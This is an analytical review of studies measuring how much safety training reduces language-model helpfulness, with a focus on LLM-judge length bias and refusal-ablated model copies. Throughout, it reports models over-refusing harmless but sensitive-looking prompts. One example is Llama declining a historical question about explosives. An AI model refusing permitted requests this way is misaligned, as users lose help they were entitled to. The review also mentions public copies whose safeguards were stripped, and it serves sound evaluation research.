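Measuring an alignment tax requires comparing the same model with and without safety training, but companies rarely release the version without it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, instead compared four open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) with publicly available copies whose refusal behavior another developer had removed.

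Such a copy differs from a model that never had safety training. It answers much of what the original refuses, but it may keep other habits from safety training, such as vagueness about risky subjects. Because it was made from the safety-trained model, it also lacks any knowledge lost in that training. The comparison can therefore miss some real losses.

### Harmless prompts that look sensitive

Most ordinary questions don't trigger the behavior that safety training teaches, so Yoon and colleagues chose harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts of ten types, including one that asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *OR-Bench* (2024) supplied two more sets. The first has about 80,000 prompts, made by generating toxic requests, rewriting each into five prompts and keeping those that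 a moderation step classed as safe. The second, its Hard subset, contains about 1,000 safe prompts that several leading models had refused. Any loss of helpfulness on these prompts is probably larger than the loss in everyday use.

Yoon and colleagues took 100 prompts from each set and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They instructed both versions of each model to answer every prompt concisely and accurately. GPT-5-mini then judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, on a five-point scale from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. They told it to prefer the answer that met more of the request and to give no credit for refusals or moralizing. They also told it to favor concise answers but to look for missing information, which could favor longer ones.

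Three volunteers, native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, each judged almost 100 of the same pairs in their own language. They gave the same verdict as GPT-5-mini about 77% of the time. When neither side called a tie, they chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of cases. This is good agreement, but it doesn't rule out a length bias, since Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the length direction from their judges without making them agree with people more often.

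### A "cost" below 50%

Yoon and colleagues call their measure Safety Cost:

Safety Cost = P(judge prefers the copy to the safety-trained model)

Safety Cost is the win rate of the copy without safety training, so 50% is parity and a higher number means the judge found the safety-trained model less helpful than the copy. A Safety Cost of 24% means that the safety-trained model won by 76 to 24, although the name can suggest that it lost a quarter of its helpfulness.

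| Safety Cost in English (%) | XSTest | OR-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.4 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.5 | 18.8 | 32.0 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21.0 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 41.3 |

Only one of the twelve values is above parity. Even on prompts chosen to expose the drawbacks of safety training, the judge mostly preferred the safety-trained model. The Qwen3 figures appear to come from runs where the model reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, its English average was 57.4%, the only clear loss among the four averages.

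Damage to the copies might explain part of this. On a set of multilingual ground-truth benchmarks, the safety-trained models scored higher than their copies in 25 of 28 combinations of model and language. (A caption in the paper describes positive differences as losses due to safety training, but as calculated, they mean the safety-trained model scored higher.) The lead was 0.6 to 2.5 points in English, but it was larger on some tests. For example, on a multilingual version of HellaSwag, Gemma-3 averaged 66.5 across ten languages and its copy averaged 59.0.

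Damage can't fully explain the difference in win rates. Gemma-3's copy lost an average of 3.8 points over five of these benchmarks, and Qwen3's lost 3.7. Yet Gemma-3's copy won only 17.5% of its English comparisons, while Qwen3's, run without reasoning, won 57.4%.

Llama's result, which was almost exactly even, has a different weakness, because its modified copy still behaved much like the original. On English prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, removing the refusal behavior raised the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 84% for Gemma-3, but only from 8% to 30% for Llama. Two similar models will each win about half their comparisons against each other, whatever effect safety training has.

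### When the safety-trained model writes more

In some of these comparisons, the safety-trained model wrote longer answers. The table gives the median length of the copy's answer divided by that of the safety-trained model's answer, so a value below 1 means the safety-trained model usually wrote more. Qwen3 answered without reasoning.

| Model | Length ratio, English | Safety Cost, English | Length ratio, other five languages | Average Safety Cost, other five languages |
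|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 17.5 | 0.94 to 1.07 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 28.4 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 50.1 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.26 | 57.4 | 1.12 to 1.25 | 47.1 |

In English, the copies' win rates rise in the same order as the relative lengths of their answers. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and the longer answers may have won because they contained more information. But a judge that favors long answers would also produce this order.

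Gemma-3's typical English answer was about 1.4 times as long as its copy's. If GPT-5-mini favors long answers, some of Gemma-3's wins came from length rather than content. The reported Safety Cost of 17.5% would then be too low, and correcting for length would raise it.

The hidden part is unlikely to be very large. By the same rough logarithmic estimate, a judge as biased toward padding as Llama 3.3-70B would favor an answer 1.4 times as long by about 7 points. Adding 7 points to Gemma-3's Safety Cost gives about 25%, still far below parity.

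It is uncertain whether GPT-5-mini favors longer or shorter answers, and the closest evidence comes from related models. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human choices in seven languages. GPT-5 chose the longer of two English answers 4.4 points less often than people did, but the longer of two Spanish answers 12.4 points more often. For GPT-5.4-mini, a later related model, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but they used the calculation that may have canceled out a real preference. If GPT-5-mini behaves like GPT-5 in English, it gave Gemma-3's longer answers too little credit, and the 17.5% figure is too high.

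Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge part of the sample again. In English, the safety-trained models' win rate was 68.7% with GPT-5.2 and 68.4% with GPT-5-mini. The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge, although two judges from the same company may share a bias.

The length measurements don't explain why Gemma-3 wrote more than its copy. Removing the refusal behavior may have changed the copy's style in other ways, or safety training itself may have lengthened Gemma-3's answers, as OpenAI's safe-completion approach can. Yuan and colleagues tested that approach on two models meant to differ only in the kind of safety training. The safe-completion model was more helpful, and OpenAI reports consistent results from automatic graders and human reviewers. A grader biased toward long answers could still exaggerate the gain.

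### The length check and what it covers

*Who Pays More for Safety?* mainly argues that Safety Cost is unequal across languages. Yoon and colleagues subtract a model's Safety Cost in English from its Safety Cost in each other language. The average gap is +19.3 points for Gemma-3, +10.9 for Qwen2.5, +0.6 for Llama and −10.3 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The copy of Gemma-3 without safety training won 36.8% of comparisons outside English and 17.5% in English, which gives the 19.3-point gap. On average, the judge preferred the safety-trained Gemma-3 in both cases, but by less outside English.

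To test whether length produced these gaps, they kept only pairs in which the longer answer was at most about one and a half times as long as the shorter one. This left 66% of the 7,200 pairs.

| Average gap to English, in points | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that part of the gap is linked to length but most of it is not. Both conclusions are about the gap between two Safety Costs, not the whole alignment tax. The gap would be 19 points whether the Safety Costs were 17 and 36 or 50 and 69, though only the second pair would include a loss. For the length-matched pairs, they report only the gaps and not the Safety Costs, so the check can't show whether matching would raise or lower Gemma-3's 17.5%.

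*MeditronFO* (2026) reports the missing figure, a length-matched win rate, but for medical fine-tuning instead of safety training. It compares fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Counting only answers of similar length lowered one fine-tuned model's win rate from 75.3% to 59.5% and another's from 59.0% to 45.5%, so the second model's apparent improvement became an apparent loss. For four other models, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a useful check. Because length-matched and raw win rates can differ this much, a safety study that publishes only gaps leaves out the more important number.

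The matching was also loose. It allowed length ratios as low as 0.67, so Gemma-3's median English pair counts as similar in length even though the copy's answer is only 0.71 times as long as the original's. Much of the length difference that could hide a loss of helpfulness therefore remains after matching. Training also affects length, so keeping only pairs of similar length selects on a result of training, which can itself distort the comparison.

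Refusals are the clearest case. A one-line refusal is far shorter than a full answer, so matching usually removes it from the sample. Gemma-3 refused more of these harmless prompts than its copy did, by about 12 percentage points in English and 21 in the other languages. Suppose that every one of these extra refusals lost its comparison. Leaving them out would then give the following Safety Costs:

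English: (17.5 − 12.3) ÷ (1 − 0.123) = 5.9%

Other languages: (36.8 − 21.3) ÷ (1 − 0.213) = 19.7%

The gap shrinks from 19.3 points to about 14, close to the 13.3 that Yoon and colleagues got by matching. The same calculation for Qwen2.5 reduces its gap from 10.9 points to about 8, and matching gave 8.0. The calculation is rough, since some refusals are long enough to remain after matching, and matching also removes many ordinary pairs. Still, it suggests that matching may have shrunk the gaps mainly by removing refusals. Refusals of harmless questions are a real loss to users, so the roughly 30% of each gap that disappeared shouldn't be counted as length bias.

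Weaker judging in other languages could also create a gap. Random verdicts pull any win rate toward 50%, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that LLM judges do better in European languages than in Asian and African ones. But almost 60% of the verdicts outside English would have to be random for randomness alone to raise Gemma-3's Safety Cost from 17.5% to 36.8%. The volunteers agreed with the judge about as often in Korean and Chinese as in English. Yoon and colleagues also translated a large sample of Chinese, Korean and Thai answers back into English and had the judge compare them again, which changed the average win rate by less than one point.

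They then repeated the comparison on 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Gemma-3's gap fell to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's to −0.1, which supports their view that the gap arises mainly on prompts that look sensitive. However, the models in this control were no longer told to be concise, which may have affected the length of their answers. The published figures are again gaps, so readers can't tell from them whether English speakers lose anything on ordinary requests.

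### Refusals and less informative answers

Refusals explain some of the copies' wins but not most of them. On the regular OR-Bench prompts, the safety-trained models refused English prompts at most 3 percentage points more often than their copies did, yet the copies won between 7.5% and 43.2% of the time. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals could account for nearly all of the wins by Gemma-3's copy, because Gemma-3 refused 22% of the English prompts, its copy refused none, and the copy won 24% of the time.

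Yoon and colleagues treat the part of the copy's win rate that refusals don't explain as hidden damage to the answers. But a copy exactly as good as the original would win half the time. On the regular OR-Bench prompts in English, Llama and its copy both refused 1%, and the copy won 43.2%. The safety-trained model won the other 56.8%, so there is no net loss to explain. Hidden damage is a better explanation where the copy wins more than half the time without many extra refusals, as in Korean, where Llama's copy won 56.2% on the same prompts with no difference in refusals.

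To learn why answers won when neither version had refused, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 assign up to three reasons to each of the judge's written explanations. The most common reasons were that the winning answer gave more practical steps or examples, or covered more of the subject. Accuracy and clear structure came next. The proportions were similar across models and languages. Yoon and colleagues infer that safety training makes answers less informative even when the model complies, which would mean that the model is withholding content.

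The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. As described, the labeling procedure covers comparisons won by either version, and in English the safety-trained models won most of them. Many of the labels must therefore describe what the safety-trained answers did better. The labels also depend on the judge's explanations of its own verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read explanations that judges had written for verdicts that disagreed with human preferences, and found that 87% of the explanations gave reasons for the judge's choice. A judge that favored an answer for its length could easily describe it as more comprehensive.

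In one of their examples, a question about testing security cameras, Qwen2.5 listed ten checks and its copy without safety training listed fourteen. The judge called the copy slightly better because it also covered camera movement, alarms and record-keeping. The copy's answer as printed has fewer words, so length bias doesn't explain the preference. But none of the extra items is sensitive, so it's hard to see why safety training would have removed them, and Qwen2.5 might have included them on another run. Asking each version the same question several times would show whether the omission is consistent.

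Another example is plain over-refusal. Someone asked Llama for historical examples of homemade explosives used in conflicts and how they were made, and it declined in two sentences. The copy without safety training gave a list, and the judge preferred that answer by a wide margin even though the judge corrected several of its facts.

### Two models trained side by side

Copies with their refusals removed are an imperfect baseline, so Yoon and colleagues also trained a version without safety data. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not yet trained to act as an assistant, on the same 60,000 instructions and answers in six languages. They then trained one version on another 20,000 ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples, which taught it to refuse harmful requests and to recognize when refusal is unnecessary.

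On 300 harmless but sensitive-looking English prompts, the version without safety examples won 57.9% of comparisons, leaving the safety-trained version with 42.1%, about 8 points below an even split. With 300 prompts, chance could account for roughly 6 points in either direction, so the loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The result was reversed in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, where the version without safety examples won only 39.5% to 43.8% of the time. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because the small models often produced garbled text. They point out that the released Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern with reasoning turned off, with a Safety Cost of 57.4% in English and lower values in other languages. This agreement in direction is some evidence that removing refusals did not create that pattern. The nearly identical English figures are partly a coincidence,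 because the two tests used models of different sizes, different safety data and partly different prompts. Qwen3 was also the only family they had the resources to train, so the experiment doesn't confirm Gemma-3's much lower figures.

The safety examples replaced some of the ordinary ones, so the safety-trained version was trained on fewer ordinary requests. That could explain some of its 8-point loss in English. But it was also trained on fewer ordinary requests in the other languages, and the judge preferred it there.

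This comparison comes closest to the ideal of one model trained with and without safety data, but Yoon and colleagues report neither refusal rates nor answer lengths for the two models. The 8 points could come from refusals, from withheld content, or from shorter answers that said the same things. Counting refusals and words in the 300 pairs of English answers would narrow the possibilities considerably.

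## Published judged drops recomputed

A reader can recompute a judged drop from the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the mean answer length, each given for the same model with and without a safety measure. Few safety papers report all of these figures. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports them for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the older Vicuna-7B.

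### Defenses that act while the model writes

The safety measures in their comparison leave the protected model's weights alone and act while it writes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. SafeDecoding, an earlier method, runs a second model with safety training alongside the first and moves the probabilities towards those of this "expert":

p = p(model) + α × [p(expert) − p(model)]

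The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) uses a smaller expert and adjusts α during the answer. Shen and colleagues' own method, Neuron Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), intervenes only when the accumulated disagreement between the two models exceeds a threshold. The protected model rates the request's risk before answering, and α is 0.9 for risky requests and 0.1 for the rest.

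None of the drops below is capability loss in the strict sense, because a developer could switch the defense off and get the old answers back. The drops show how a safety measure changes a judged score, but not the effect of safety fine-tuning.

GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The reference answers came from SafeDecoding, apparently running on the same model.

| Model | Defense | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Standard error | Length-controlled win rate |
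|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1,616 | 64.63 | 1.69 | 63.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NGSD | 1,366 | 53.73 | 1.76 | 56.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SSD | 1,378 | 37.02 | 1.70 | 37.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 1,108 | 66.83 | 1.64 | 66.85 |
| Vicuna-7B | NGSD | 1,015 | 64.18 | 1.69 | 65.17 |
| Vicuna-7B | SSD | 1,155 | 57.89 | 1.74 | 55.87 |

Each drop is the undefended score minus the defended score. The comparison can also include SafeDecoding, because its win rate against itself is 50% by definition, with or without the correction.

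| Model and defense | Change in length | Raw drop | Standard error of raw drop | Corrected drop | Share of drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NGSD | −250 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 39% |
| Llama, SSD | −238 | 27.6 | 2.4 | 26.5 | 4% |
| Llama, SafeDecoding | Not printed | 14.6 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 8% |
| Vicuna, NGSD | −93 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 37% |
| Vicuna, SSD | +47 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 | −23% |
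| Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Not printed | 16.8 | 1.6 | 16.9 | 0% |

The standard errors for NGSD and SSD treat the two win rates as independent. Both rates come from the same 805 instructions, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller. NGSD's drop on Vicuna is still about the size of its error, so the 37% in that row means very little. The other five raw drops are too large to be due to chance.

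Length matters most for NGSD on Llama, where the correction removes more than a third of the drop, but the correction removes almost nothing from the largest drop in the table. On Vicuna, SSD's answers were longer than the undefended model's, and the correction makes SSD look worse. Across all six rows, the correction reduces the total drop from 81.6 points to 76.2, or by about 7%. This figure comes from one paper with one judge, and the rows for each model share a baseline.

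### Similar cuts, different corrections

NGSD and SSD shortened Llama's answers by almost the same amount, yet correcting for length removed 4.2 points from NGSD's drop in win rate and 1.1 from SSD's. The correction lowers the undefended Llama's win rate by 1.1 points, which shrinks both drops equally. It also raises NGSD's win rate by 3.1 points but leaves SSD's unchanged, so the 4% removed from SSD's drop comes entirely from the undefended model's lower score.

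This can happen because the correction has a separate length effect for each model. NGSD's answers evidently lost more often when they were short relative to the reference, while length hardly predicted the verdict for SSD.

Refusals may be part of the reason. They are usually short, but Shen and colleagues print an SSD answer to a harmful request in which Vicuna repeats the same sentence of refusal over and over. NGSD has a rule that ends the answer soon after a refusal. If SSD sometimes repeats refusals like this on harmless instructions too, some of its worst answers are long, and the mean length of 1,378 characters combines shortened answers with long, repetitive refusals. The printed example involves a deliberate attack on the model, so it doesn't show how often this happens on AlpacaEval.

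Other tests of the same defenses also suggest that most of SSD's 27.6-point drop on Llama is real. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.8% with NGSD and to 69.1% with SSD. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share of requests it helped with fell from 22.0% to 16.5% with NGSD and to 11.0% with SSD.

The 39% figure for NGSD is more likely to overestimate length bias than underestimate it, because the regression can attribute the effect of lost content to shorter length.

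### Fine-tuned models rarely come with both figures

Studies that fine-tune a model for safety would be better evidence, but they usually omit at least one number needed for the recomputation. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three small models to reason about a request's safety before answering. The models gained reward for refusing harmful requests and lost it for refusing harmless ones. A separate reward model gave extra credit for helpful answers that were better than the trained model's average. The paper reports AlpacaEval win rates for each model against its original version, but not length-controlled win rates or answer lengths.

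| Model | Win rate against its earlier version | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 56.7 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9 | +2.9 |

All three win rates are above parity, so there is no drop to correct, but they may overstate the improvement. Llama won 60% of its comparisons after training but got noticeably worse at mathematics. It may have improved at ordinary conversation while losing some skill at calculation, or training with the reward model may have led it to write longer answers, which the judge favored. The judge saw only the final answers, so the safety reasoning itself can't have added to their length, but without word counts we can't tell whether the answers got longer.

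Other studies use no judge, so they have no judged helpfulness score to recompute. *SafeEvo* (2026) fine-tuned several models on safety data and tested them on ground-truth benchmarks. With DPO, one model's over-refusal rate rose from 5.2% to 34.8%, while its mathematics score rose by 3.7 points. The length check by Yoon and colleagues covers the gap between languages but not the drop itself.

Papers on general fine-tuning report the length-controlled win rate much more often than safety papers do. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the training methods raised a small model's raw win rate, but many of them lowered its length-controlled win rate. A safety paper that reports only the raw figure could therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

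### Dividing a change in reward by length

Before LLM judges became common, researchers often scored helpfulness with reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, worked out a simple way to separate length from the rest of a change in reward. They sorted a model's answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide, then compared the average reward within each band:

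NRG = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × [R(after, b) − R(before, b)]

NRG stands for non-length reward gain. R is the average reward in band b, n_b is the number of answers in that band from both versions combined, and N is the total number of answers. The rest of the overall change comes from answers moving into longer or shorter bands.

They applied this to Llama-7B models trained to be more helpful, using three sets of preference data.

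| Preference data | Mean length in tokens, before → after | Total gain in reward | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, all but 2% of the apparent improvement went along with longer answers. That estimate is shaky because few answers from the two versions fell into the same length bands. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained a version that had to stay closer to the original model, and 15% of its improvement was not associated with length.

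The same calculation works for a drop. Suppose safety training changes 100 answers as follows (the figures are invented, and the bands are much wider than 20 tokens):

| Length band | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Medium | 40 | 2.0 | 40 | 1.8 |
| Long | 40 | 3.0 | 10 | 2.8 |

The average reward falls from 2.2 to 1.4, a loss of 0.8. Within every length band it falls by only 0.2, so the non-length loss is a quarter of the total. The other three-quarters come from short answers replacing long ones.

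As with the regression, those three-quarters can include lost content as well as bias. The calculation also puts one-line refusals in the short band and compares them with short answers from before training. If those answers also scored badly, most of the drop caused by refusals will look like an effect of length, so refused prompts again need a separate count.

Another of their experiments shows that a judge need not share a reward model's bias toward length. Singhal and colleagues had the untrained model write eight answers to each prompt, kept the longest, and had LLM judges compare it with the model's ordinary answer. On the RLCD conversations, the longest answers were on average twice as long as the ordinary ones but won only 52% of the time. On the other two sets, they won 48% and 57% of the time. Training a model with a reward based only on length produced higher win rates, from 56%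 to 64%, close to those from ordinary reward models. The trained model's answers were shorter than the longest-of-eight answers on two of the three sets, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write more descriptively.

### Two older reports of the tension

Reports of a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness predate most of the judges discussed so far. A standard reference is *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They collected people's choices between answers for each aim, then evaluated the models trained on those choices with reward models and further human choices. Length-controlled win rates did not yet exist.

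Length may contribute to that conflict. In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues describe training a harmlessness reward model on Anthropic's data and using it to score sets of eight answers to the same prompt. The correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, compared with between 0.55 and 0.72 for their three helpfulness reward models. The harmlessness model therefore tended to score short answers higher, while the helpfulness models tended to score long ones higher, so their scores for an answer could differ partly because of its length.

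The conflict may still be real. Singhal and colleagues point out that a short response, such as declining to answer, is often harmless, so the harmlessness model may have been right to score it higher. They also measured the correlation on their own reward model, not Anthropic's. Measuring how much length contributed in 2022 would require the individual answers, with a helpfulness score and word count for each. Non-length gain could then be calculated for the helpful-only model and the one trained for both aims.

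In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to manage the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. After three rounds, people marked 2.5% of its answers as harmful, down from 53.1%, on a set of test prompts that included many attempts to provoke harmful answers.

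Helpfulness rose as well. The final model rated 245 Elo points above Alpaca-7B when GPT-4 was the judge and 364 points above when people were. Elo is a rating system from chess that predicts win rates from the difference between two ratings, and these gaps correspond to win rates of about 80% and 89%. The main result therefore contains no drop in helpfulness to correct, though longer answers could have inflated the gain. The gain was smaller under GPT-4 than under human judges, so a bias peculiar to GPT-4 probably doesn't explain it, but a preference for length that GPT-4 and people share might.

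A tradeoff does appear in a side experiment. Dai and colleagues trained seven more versions, each to maximize

reward = helpfulness − ν × harm

with a fixed weight ν between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4, versions with a high weight became safer at the expense of helpfulness, and versions with a low weight did the opposite. If a heavier penalty on harm also made answers shorter, a judge that favors length would make this tradeoff look steeper than it is. The plotted win rates have no lengths beside them. But Dai and colleagues released their data and code, so another team could retrain the seven versions, count the words and have a current judge compare the answers again. Until someone does, the length share of this tradeoff is unknown.

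### Limits from raw scores and lengths alone

When a paper reports raw win rates and mean lengths but no length-corrected win rate, a reader can still estimate how much of a drop in win rate could be due to length. This works only if the answers became shorter, and the reader first has to remove the wins lost to refusals from the drop and the refusals' lengths from the means.

An upper limit for the rest can come from padding experiments:

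largest effect = B × ln(old length ÷ new length) ÷ ln 2.8

B is the number of points above parity that a judge gave to answers padded to 2.8 times their length. B was 22 for Llama 3.3-70B, the most biased judge in Soumik's experiment. The formula uses the same logarithmic assumption as the earlier estimates.

For NGSD on Llama, the ratio is 1,616 ÷ 1,366 = 1.18. With B = 22, length explains at most 3.6 points of the 10.9-point drop, or about a third. For SSD, it explains at most 3.4 points of the 27.6-point drop, or about an eighth. The published correction removed 4.2 points from NGSD's drop, slightly more than the 3.6-point limit. Either GPT-4 Turbo favors long answers more than Llama 3.3-70B does, or the correction also removed some of the penalty for missing content.

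The formula can also run backwards, to show how short the answers would have to become before length could explain everything:

| Drop in win rate | Length needed after training, as a share of the old length |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 87% |
| 7 points | 72% |
| 15 points | 50% |
| 28 points | 27% |

SSD's answers on Llama kept 85% of their length, but they would have had to shrink to 27% for length bias alone to explain the judged drop. With a less biased judge, they would have had to be even shorter. By the same formula, longer answers alone could produce some reported gains. With a judge like Llama 3.3-70B, a model would win 60% of its comparisons if its answers became 1.6 times as long, the same win rate that Zhang and colleagues report for their Llama model.

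Papers that print both the raw and length-corrected win rates give a different range. *AlphaPO* (2025) compares DPO with two of its variants, SimPO and AlphaPO, on general helpfulness. The last column below shows how many points the length correction moved the comparison per 100 characters of difference in length.

| Comparison | Change in length (characters) | Change in raw win rate | Change in corrected win rate | Points per 100 characters |
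|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO → SimPO | +296 | +9.0 | +7.8 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO → AlphaPO | −233 | +3.0 | +3.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO → SimPO | −126 | +0.1 | +2.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B (second version), DPO → SimPO | −168 | +0.9 | +4.5 | 2.1 |

The correction here ranges from 0.1 to 2.2 points per 100 characters, so the corrections in Shen and colleagues' table should fall in roughly the same range.

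| Model and defense | Predicted correction | Published correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, NGSD | 0.3 to 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama, SSD | 0.3 to 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Vicuna, NGSD | 0.1 to 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna, SSD | −1.0 to −0.1 | −2.0 |

The range holds in three of the four cases. It fails in the case where mean length changed least, by 47 characters, and so small a change in the mean is weak evidence about individual answers. The range, like the correction itself, can include lost content.

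These limits are more informative for larger drops. With SSD on Llama, length accounts for between 1% and 19% of the loss, so most of the loss has other causes. With NGSD on the same model, the drop is smaller, and a nearly identical cut in length could account for 3% to 51% of it. To tell whether length explains most of a drop that small, a reader needs the corrected win rate or the answers themselves.

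## Capability tests that use no judge

If safety training lowers a model's score on mathematics problems with known answers, a judge's preference for long answers can't be the reason. Win rates can't replace these tests, since Feuer and colleagues found no correlation between judges' preferences and benchmark scores. The largest losses discussed here are in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

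### Seven points or thirty-one

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had already trained to reason. They used 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, from one of two datasets. In SafeChain, each refusal follows several paragraphs of reasoning about the request. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!"

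The reasoning tests were AIME24 (30 competition math problems), GPQA (198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH500 (500 math problems). For safety, a moderation model flagged harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions, so only the reasoning half of this tradeoff was measured without a judge.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
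| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse than it had before its reasoning training.

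The smaller loss, 7.09 points, is uncertain, partly because the average gives AIME24's 30 problems as much weight as MATH500's 500. Three AIME problems account for 3.3 of those points. If we treat the questions as random samples, the loss has a standard error of about 4 points, or somewhat less because both versions answered the same questions. The larger loss, from DirectRefusal, is more than seven times its standard error.

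Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models built on the same base. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only 1 point, but the model still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, down from 50.7%. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making it safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. They conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

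### Did the models stop reasoning?

Length can affect these scores too, but for a different reason than with a judge. A reasoning model works out its answer in the text it writes first. If training on one-sentence thoughts leads it to write only one sentence of reasoning about an integral, it will probably get the integral wrong. That loss is real even though shorter reasoning causes it, because the user receives a wrong answer. The model may have lost the habit of reasoning at length rather than the knowledge it needs, and other training might restore that habit.

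Huang and colleagues report no reasoning lengths for the three benchmarks, so their results can't confirm this explanation. They print the reasoning for one question, a request to translate a swear word into Spanish. The original model wrote more than 731 words of reasoning, the SafeChain version more than 211, and the DirectRefusal version six. The model was supposed to refuse that question, so brief reasoning there doesn't show that it also reasons briefly about mathematics.

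In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 1,000 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones. They directly varied the reasoning that came with the refusals, using none, a short passage from GPT-4o, or a longer one from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

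| Model | Before | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 | 66.8 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 | 54.4 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Refusals without reasoning badly damaged the two larger models but had little effect on the smaller ones. Oddly, the two larger models dropped sharply on different tasks. The 32B model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH500 but improved slightly at programming, while Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9 to 25.9 at programming and lost less than 2 points on MATH500.

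Over-refusal probably doesn't explain these falls, because the two models refused only 1.3 percentage points more of the harmless questions in XSTest than before. A model that had learned to skip its reasoning steps on some kinds of problem would produce this pattern. Confirming that would require counting the words of reasoning on each benchmark, and Zhang, Loye and colleagues' main results give accuracy without those counts.

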